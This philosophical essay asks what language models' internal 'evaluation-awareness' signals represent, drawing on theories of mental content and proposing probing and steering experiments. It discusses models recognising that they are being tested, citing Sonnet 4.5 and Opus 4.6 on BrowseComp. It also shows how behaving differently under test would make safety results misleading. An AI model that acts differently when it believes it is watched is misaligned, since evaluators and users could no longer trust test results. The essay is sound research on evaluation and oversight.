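The argument also depends on a step from words to internal states. Tyler Burge took a similar step for people in 1979, using the example of a man with arthritis who comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. The man accepts his doctor's correction that arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up among people who also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, his body and brain could have had exactly the same history, but his belief would have been about a different ailment and could have been true. So other people's use of a word can partly determine the content of a thought.

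Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related claim about models' internal representations. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. A language model adds a link to this chain of testimony. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a representation to have a suitable function from training or learning, so we would still need to explain how the signal acquired the function of tracking tests.

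### Outputs without meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the third premise. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a particular occasion, and that language models have no such intentions. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for an animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window", though everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge that she said something false, so "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to.

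"You're testing me" is ambiguous too. It can mean that someone is assessing me or that someone is trying my patience. Sonnet 4.5 then asked for honesty about what was happening, which makes the first reading more natural. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, that request helps readers choose a useful interpretation, but the model's sentence has neither meaning. They call the meaning readers supply "ersatz" because readers are in effect pretending that a competent speaker produced the words.

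One reply to the argument from deference is that borrowing a word's meaning also requires an intention to keep that meaning. In Kripke's example, someone learns the name "Napoleon" from people talking about the emperor, but gives it to a pet aardvark and now uses it to refer to the aardvark.

Part of their case against intentions in models is weak. They object that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has, but this is true only where the word enters the network. As Grindrod explains with the word "bank", later layers produce a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and researchers usually look for the evaluation signal in those layers.

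Their claim that meaning requires intentions is harder to dismiss. They allow for implicit intentions, which consist in a thought's role in explaining what the speaker says. If the signal represented *being tested* and led the model to write "I think you're testing me", the model might meet this condition. But we would have to know what the signal represents before we could know what the sentence means, so we couldn't use the sentence to find out what the signal represents.

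Grindrod's defence of meaningful outputs doesn't help with this step either, because it holds that outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no internal states with content. Grindrod also doubts that training gives the model any such states. On this view, the sentence could mean that someone is testing the model even if the signal behind it were only about lettered options. Burge's example connects public meaning to a state, but that state is already a belief, which the patient expresses with the word "arthritis". We don't know whether the signal is likewise a belief that the model expresses with the word "test".

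Researchers disagree on the broader question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that it could.

### Prompting a word without sharing its meaning

The fourth premise is false as it stands, because a state needn't represent what its effects represent. A smell may prompt you to shout "fire", but your sense of smell represents an odour, not a fire. Hunger can make you talk about bread even though hunger isn't about bread. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the related point that "not every effect of a cause is a representation of its cause".

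The signal could easily work like the smell. In training text, lettered options often appear near the word "test", so a state that detected only lettered options might raise a model's chance of mentioning a test from 1% to 10%. The second premise would then be true, but the state would be about *benchmark form*.

Researchers could check whether the signal is tied to the claim that this is a test by strengthening it and comparing the probabilities of "this is a test" and "this is not a test". If both rise by a similar amount, the signal brings up the subject of tests without favouring the claim. They could also measure the probability of "this situation is made up". If that rises most, the argument from words would favour *constructed scenario*. They should also try sentences that express the claim in other words or other languages, since a state with the content *being tested* shouldn't depend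 on one English word.

Burge's patient changes his mind when the doctor corrects his use of "arthritis". Researchers could also try a similar correction on a model. They could tell it that the word "evaluation" doesn't cover exam questions that students paste in to study, then check whether the signal falls on the next such question. As a control, they could tell it that the word does cover these questions. If the signal changed in the direction the definition implied, this would be some evidence of deference. If only the model's use of the word changed, the signal would look less like the thought that the word expresses.

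Feature labels are even weaker evidence than the model's own words. Transformer mentions that one of the features that grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training was labelled "rationalism and AI safety", and suggests that the model learned to recognise when people were setting it up. But that label describes a subject, and a feature for that subject could be just as active on a blog post about AI safety as in a test.

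A feature's label is a researcher's hypothesis about what the feature represents. The label's words have a public meaning because a person wrote them, but they don't give the feature that meaning, just as writing "salt" on a jar of sugar doesn't change what is in the jar. Researchers need other evidence to test the hypothesis.

### What a state leads a model to conclude

On inferential-role theories, a state's content depends on which other states lead to it and what it leads the system to conclude. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) illustrates this with postage stamps. A stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. It needs no particular appearance, so a country could make its stamps from clear glass, or make them too small to see or larger than a house. When credit cards appeared,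 people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp is connected to the concept of payment.

A multiple-choice question, a coding task and a fictional office scenario look nothing alike, but each can be used to evaluate a model. Under an inferential-role theory, the representation could have the content *being tested* even if tests shared no common appearance, as long as it led the model to the conclusions that follow from being tested.

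Piantadosi and Hill also claim that we can determine a model's meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or training objective. This conflicts with teleosemantics, because it makes the model's training history irrelevant. On the inferential view, the same internal relations give the same conceptual roles, even if *being tested* never varied during training.

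In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) instead apply the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of the theory, which grounds meaning in inferences and the norms that language users apply to one another. They think it suits language models because it doesn't require deciding first whether models have minds or intentions. For the same reason, it has more to do with what models write than with their activations. If a model writes "you're testing me" and then promises to ship the auditor's order, someone can ask it to explain the inconsistency, but nobody can challenge an activation that way.

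A general objection to inferential-role theories is that inferences among representations don't determine what the representations refer to. People on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same conclusions about "water" but refer to different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and something must connect one of them to our world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its behavior fits the rules for "and", but the same pattern could describe the lights on an electrical panel.

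The worry is that the signal represents a student's exam rather than a test of the model. In an exam, someone will grade the student's answers, there is an answer key, and the result may affect the student's future. A state linked to these ideas could activate on the photosynthesis question and correctly represent it as part of an exam for students. To represent being tested, the state must lead to conclusions about the model's own answer.

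Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a conceptual role, more important for some concepts than others. Reference clearly matters here, because a false alarm is an error only if the signal is about whether someone is actually testing the model.

### Conclusions that follow only from a test

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should study models' representations, not just use thought experiments, to settle whether those representations are grounded. The inferential view suggests a way to study the evaluation-awareness signal, because "this is a test" and "this prompt looks artificial" support different conclusions.

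| Conclusion | From benchmark form | From constructed scenario | From being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an answer key | usually | no | sometimes |
| The people in the prompt do not exist | no | usually | no |
| Someone will grade this model's answer | no | no | yes |
| The result bears on this model's release | no | no | sometimes |

Every test of a model implies that someone will grade its answer or use it to assess the model in some other way. The conclusions about an answer key and a release don't always follow, because a test of essay writing may have no key and some tests don't come before a release. Having a correct answer also doesn't make a question a test, since the photosynthesis question has a correct option even when a student pastes it in.

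Strengthening the signal and checking whether the model mentions grades isn't enough, because "grade" and "test" often occur together and the signal might make both words likelier by association. A better method is to give the model an arbitrary rule that it must combine with the conclusion that its answer is being graded. For example, the prompt could state that graded answers go to Room 7 and all others go to Room 9, then ask where this answer will go. A second version would swap the rooms.

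Let p be the probability that the model answers "Room 7". The effect of steering on the log-odds is

Δ = ln[p / (1 − p)] with steering − ln[p / (1 − p)] without steering

and the part that depends on the rule is

(Δ in the original version − Δ in the swapped version) / 2

Suppose steering raises p from 50% to 80% in the original version and lowers it from 50% to 20% in the swapped version. The values of Δ are about 1.39 and −1.39, so the rule-dependent effect is 1.39. If steering raises p to 80% in both versions, the effect is zero, and steering has only made the model more likely to write "7".

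The researchers would repeat this with a rule about whether the people in the prompt exist, and another about whether the question comes from a student's exam. A signal for *being tested* should have its main effect under the rule about grading the model's own answer, and a signal for *constructed scenario* under the rule about whether the people exist. Like the credit card in Piantadosi and Hill's example, the arbitrary rule is new information about one concept that the model has to apply to another.

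A signal about the prompt's appearance could still pass this test, because a model could infer from how the prompt looks that someone will grade its answer. Researchers could check for this by adding an innocent explanation to the prompt, such as that a student copied the question from an old exam and nobody will grade the reply. If the signal is about *benchmark form*, strengthening it should then have little effect on the choice of room, because the explanation accounts for the question's form. If the signal is about *being tested*, strengthening it should still push the model towards the room for graded answers, despite the explanation.

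### Working out which evaluation it is

Models can also draw conclusions about evaluations without any steering. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. While working on a question, the model inferred that it was in an evaluation and then worked out which one.

The BrowseComp case is better evidence about inferential role than an isolated remark about testing, because the model used one conclusion to reach another. BrowseComp questions don't have lettered options, so the narrowest version of *benchmark form* can't explain the model's reasoning. *Constructed scenario* doesn't explain the second conclusion either, since most invented situations don't belong to a benchmark.

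But the model could have identified the benchmark by assuming only that the question came from one. You might recognise a past exam question in a friend's homework and name the exam without thinking you are being examined. Naming the benchmark is therefore evidence that the model represents where the question came from. The model's claim that it was itself in an evaluation is closer to evidence that it represents *being tested*, but the claim appears in its written reasoning, so the dispute over what such sentences mean applies here too.

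This reasoning may or may not involve the state that probes find. Researchers usually apply probes at the end of the prompt, whereas Opus 4.6 reached its conclusion while working on the task. A model also processes the text it has already written, so once it writes "this may be an evaluation", the probe's signal could rise just because the word "evaluation" has appeared.

The evaluation-awareness signal might be high before the model first mentions an evaluation and help produce the mention, or it might rise only afterwards, or play no part in the reasoning. To find out, researchers could fit a direction for the signal in an open model, then record the activation along it at every token while the model works on similar questions. They would compare the tokens just before the first mention with tokens at the same point in runs that never mention an evaluation. They could then suppress the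 direction only at the tokens just before the mention, and check whether the model still concludes that it is in an evaluation and still names the right evaluation.

Existing results from other tasks don't settle this. Suppressing the signal makes several models mention tests less often, which suggests that it contributes to such reasoning. But Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation across prompts between the signal and these mentions. Both findings could hold if the signal is already high enough on most test prompts and something else determines whether the model mentions a test. They could also both hold if the model has more than one state related to evaluation. The model could then use one state to reason correctly about being tested, while the state the probe finds is only about what the prompt looks like.

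## Whether there must be a single correct answer

The theories so far are all attempts to give the signal one content, and they differ on which one. Some philosophers think any such attempt is a mistake. People might mean three different things when they say it isn't clear what the signal is about, and it helps to separate these before turning to those philosophers.

People who say there is no single correct answer might mean that nobody knows it yet. The representation could be about being tested even though no one has run the experiment that would show it. A good reason to believe the answer is unknown is that we lack a specific fact that everyone agrees would matter, such as whether Devbunova's paired probe detects context or only which dataset a prompt came from.

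Or they might mean that the content is coarse, such as "something staged", which is true of both tests and made-up situations. Coarse content can still be definite, just as "animal" is as definite as "dog". If the signal had this content, a high reading would be correct for the novelist's message and wrong only for ordinary use. Evidence for this view would be a signal that is equally high on fiction and on tests, stays high when the prompt makes clear which of the two it is, and has the same effect on the output either way.

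The strongest claim is that there is no fact about which content is right. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls a theory indeterminate if a representation can meet its conditions for several contents at once. To show that the evaluation-awareness representation has no single content, someone would have to argue that several contents would still fit equally well even if we knew all of the representation's causes, training history and effects. It isn't enough to show that they fit equally well under one theory, because a better theory might favor one of them, or that theories disagree, because one of the theories may be right.

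Vagueness is a separate issue. A question with two options on separate lines may be a borderline case of benchmark form, but *benchmark form* could still be the representation's correct content. Bergman used vagueness in an earlier paper to argue that some representations are indeterminate, but now thinks vagueness and indeterminacy are probably different phenomena.

### Interpretations and glosses

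In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which is right. In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post, Daniel Weiskopf says that naturalistic theories of content probably can't solve this problem with the resources they are limited to. Dan Ryder replies that causal explanations favour whole objects. For example, we say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. Rejecting this preference everywhere would mean giving up much more than mental content.

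For the signal, the equivalent puzzle is whether it means "test" or "stage of a test". Both apply to exactly the same prompts, so the choice doesn't affect which prompts count as false alarms. Evaluators can leave Quine's puzzle unsolved because the meanings they need to distinguish, *benchmark form*, *constructed scenario* and *being tested*, don't always apply to the same prompts.

Daniel Dennett holds that we find out what a system represents by looking for the interpretation that makes best sense of its behaviour, and that if two interpretations do equally well, no deeper fact settles which is correct. One of his examples is a drinks machine with a detector for American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin also sets off the detector. Whether the detector is now making mistakes depends on what its new owners want it to accept.

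Similarly, a school might use a model's signal to flag pasted exam questions, while a testing company uses the same signal to check whether its tests are recognisable. A high signal on the student's question would be correct for the school's purpose but not for the company's. But Dennett's view doesn't make every interpretation equally good. For instance, the proposed experiment with rooms for graded and ungraded answers could show that *being tested* explains a model's behaviour better than *benchmark form* does.

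Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, separates the scientific theory of a system from the contents that scientists ascribe to it. The theory describes the computation, the mechanisms that carry it out, and the reliable correlations between internal states and the world. Content is an "intentional gloss" that connects the theory to the ability being explained. We say that a frog's internal state represents flies when we want to explain the frog's place in its habitat, but "small dark moving thing" may serve better for explaining how its visual system works. On this view, a researcher tracing how early layers compute a model's evaluation-awareness signal could describe it as a detector of lettered options, and an auditor explaining a refusal could say that the model represented itself as being tested.

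A gloss still needs evidence. Egan points out that we could interpret a system's states as representing stock prices only if they tracked the market. The gloss *being tested* doesn't yet have comparable support, because most experiments label prompts by their origin or form. Egan also allows content to serve as a placeholder while a theory is incomplete, as when the vision scientist David Marr called a structure an EDGE. "Evaluation awareness" may be such a placeholder.

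The main dispute is whether explanatory facts can determine a single content independently of our interests. Shea prefers "nutritious flying object" as the content of the frog's representation because it directly explains how the frog gets fed. "Small dark moving thing" explains this only if we add that such things are usually food. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, answers that the frog exploits both correlations and that we are the ones who prefer the shorter explanation. Shea holds that explanatory relations are objective features of the world. Egan accepts that the correlations are objective but says there are too many of them to determine a single content.

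### Several contents at once

Collier (2018) argues in *Seeing Past Causes* that one state can have two contents because each explains something different. In toads, "wormy" explains how the visual circuit processes images, and "prey" explains why snapping is an appropriate response. A certain red earthworm tastes bad to toads and isn't prey, but it activates the same cells, and the toad snaps at it. The toad's state correctly represents the worm's shape but misrepresents it as prey.

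Collier imagines a second kind of toad that finds the same prey by colour instead of shape. Both kinds catch the same amount of prey, but natural selection might favour one because its detector takes fewer resources to maintain. Finding prey and detecting a particular shape therefore contribute separately to fitness, so the toad's cells have two functions, and their content isn't the disjunctive "wormy or prey".

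Collier's argument requires a function for each content. *Being tested* didn't vary in training, so the argument doesn't support saying the same about the student's exam question, that a high signal is correct about its form and wrong about testing. The kind of grader would be a better second content if identical questions sometimes went to different kinds of grader.

Collier's argument also relies on the direct connection between the toad's cells and its prey-catching movements. Humans use their red-detecting cells in many activities, so Collier thinks these cells may represent only red, even if they first evolved to help our ancestors find ripe fruit. The evaluation signal seems closer to the red detectors. Steering has changed refusals, coding style and mentions of tests, though in different models, so no single behaviour supplies the second content.

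On Bergman's version of pluralism, a state can have several contents without having a separate job for each. Each candidate content describes one way a present use of the state can resemble past successful uses, so correctness comes in degrees. The frog's state is a better indicator of specks than of insects, but snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. Bergman calls the result a "mosaic" of norms. This approach works only if the contents are compatible, and the three candidates for the signal are, since all three are true of an ordinary benchmark item.

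Bergman acknowledges drawbacks to the mosaic. We usually think of truth as all or nothing, so a state that is correct in some respects and not others can't simply be true or false. The basic theory also allows that the frog represents the image on its own retina, which hardly anyone believes.

### Why error seems to need one content

Fodor thought that if aboutness is real, it must depend on facts that aren't themselves about meaning. If this is right, our purposes can't settle what the signal is about. Another argument for a single correct answer is that if we leave open whether the signal is about testing or artificial-looking prompts, we also leave open whether the student's question is a false alarm.

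Egan accepts that error and definite content are connected, but thinks our explanatory purposes can supply the content. In the Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says that a common function of ascribing content to a state is to let us assess its accuracy. Bergman instead keeps several standards and says which one the state has failed to meet.

Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that views like Egan's threaten to collapse into dualism, the denial that there is any content, or the naturalism they were supposed to replace. If researchers' purposes give the signal its content, we can ask what gives those purposes their content, and answering with another gloss would only postpone the question. The worry seems less serious for a language model than for a theory of all minds, because people's thoughts could have content of their own while the signal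 has only the content people give it, as a road sign does.

*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues more narrowly against Egan that content sometimes belongs to the theory proper. Even if that is right, the evaluation signal may not be such a case.

Artiga objects to pluralism on the grounds that a theory can avoid indeterminacy and still be bad. For example, it could hold that every mental state means "today is Tuesday". Artiga's solution is to take all the properties that explain why responses to a state succeeded and select the one that best explains why the others occur together. An insect is small, winged and nutritious because it is a mosquito, but being small doesn't make it nutritious. So on this account, if dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, their target-detecting neurons would represent mosquitoes.

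Artiga's comparison includes only properties that explain past success, so *being tested* is included only if it varied in training. If it did, the comparison seems to favour it, because an evaluator's decision to test a model explains why a prompt has lettered options, why nobody needs the answer and why a program grades it. Lettered options explain much less.

In pretraining, the relevant properties would be those of web pages with quizzes, which have lettered options, questions that make sense on their own, and answer keys. These appear together because someone wrote the questions to assess people. Artiga's rule might therefore give the signal the content "written to assess somebody", which is about a prompt's origin but is true of the student's pasted exam question. The result depends on whether that origin helped explain successful predictions or the visible features were enough to explain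 them.

Even Artiga allows content to be somewhat broad. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, so their state may represent "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper". If quizzes, safety tests and staged dialogues all helped shape a model's signal, its content might likewise be broad, though it would still be a single content.

### What each candidate means for test results

A content predicts when the signal will be high only if the signal usually works, so the following predictions all assume that it does.

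If the signal is about *benchmark form*, it should fall when an evaluator rewrites multiple-choice questions on dangerous chemistry as plain requests, and rise when students paste in exam questions. Any special behaviour the model shows on benchmarks would then affect those students too, so benchmark results would be a good guide to real requests in the same format but a poorer guide to ordinary conversation.

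If the signal is about a *constructed scenario*, a user role-playing a smuggler should raise it. The results of a safety test about an imaginary fraud should then carry over better to role-play than to a company's real email. Using real documents might make the test more representative, but removing the lettered options wouldn't.

If the representation is about *being tested*, it should activate more strongly on a plain request to shorten a cover letter when a developer's note says that a reviewer will score the reply to compare several models. An evaluator could then remove every sign that the prompt was made up and still measure high activation if the model can open a folder containing the scoring instructions. The model might behave differently for users who give it no evidence of a test.

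These differences can change what a test result implies. Suppose a model helps with 2% of harmful requests when the signal is high and 12% when it is low, whatever raised it. In a safety test where the signal is always high, the model helps 2% of the time. If a share q of real harmful requests raise the signal, the expected rate in real use is

2% × q + 12% × (1 − q)

The shares in this table are invented, but they show how much could depend on the signal's content.

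| Content of the signal | Real harmful requests that raise it | Expected rate of help in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark form | 5%, the ones that look like test items | 11.5% |
| Constructed scenario | 40%, the ones framed as fiction or role-play | 8% |
| Being tested | almost none | about 12% |

A developer who can run a probe on real conversations could measure q directly, without deciding what the signal is about. This supports Egan's claim that the correlations provide the explanation. But before a release there are no real conversations with the new model, so developers have to predict which requests will raise the signal. A hypothesis about content helps them do that. They can also use it to decide which responses to count as errors if they retrain the model.

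### Whether the three predictions conflict

A pluralist can't use all three candidate contents to predict when the signal will be high, because their predictions sometimes conflict. Each candidate predicts when a working signal will be low as well as when it will be high. On the graded cover letter, *being tested* predicts a high signal and *benchmark form* predicts a low one, and the same activation can't be both. The predictions about high signals are compatible on their own, since one signal could be high on the student's question, the smuggling role-play and the graded cover letter.

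A pluralist can still accept three verdicts on one activation. In Collier's toad example, "wormy" predicts when the cells will fire, and "prey" explains why firing is useful. If *benchmark form* corresponds to "wormy", evaluators should use it to predict the signal. They should then expect a low signal on the graded cover letter. A pluralist could call that low signal correct about form and a miss about testing.

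If the signal were high on all three prompts and low in ordinary use, one coarse content would explain the pattern more simply than three separate ones. Researchers would also need to check that they had measured a single state, because different measures of evaluation awareness barely correlate and Noël's directions depended heavily on the wording used to find them. A model might have one state for exam-like text and another for evidence of grading, each with a single definite content. To find out, researchers could record several directions on the same three prompts, then suppress each one separately and compare the effects.
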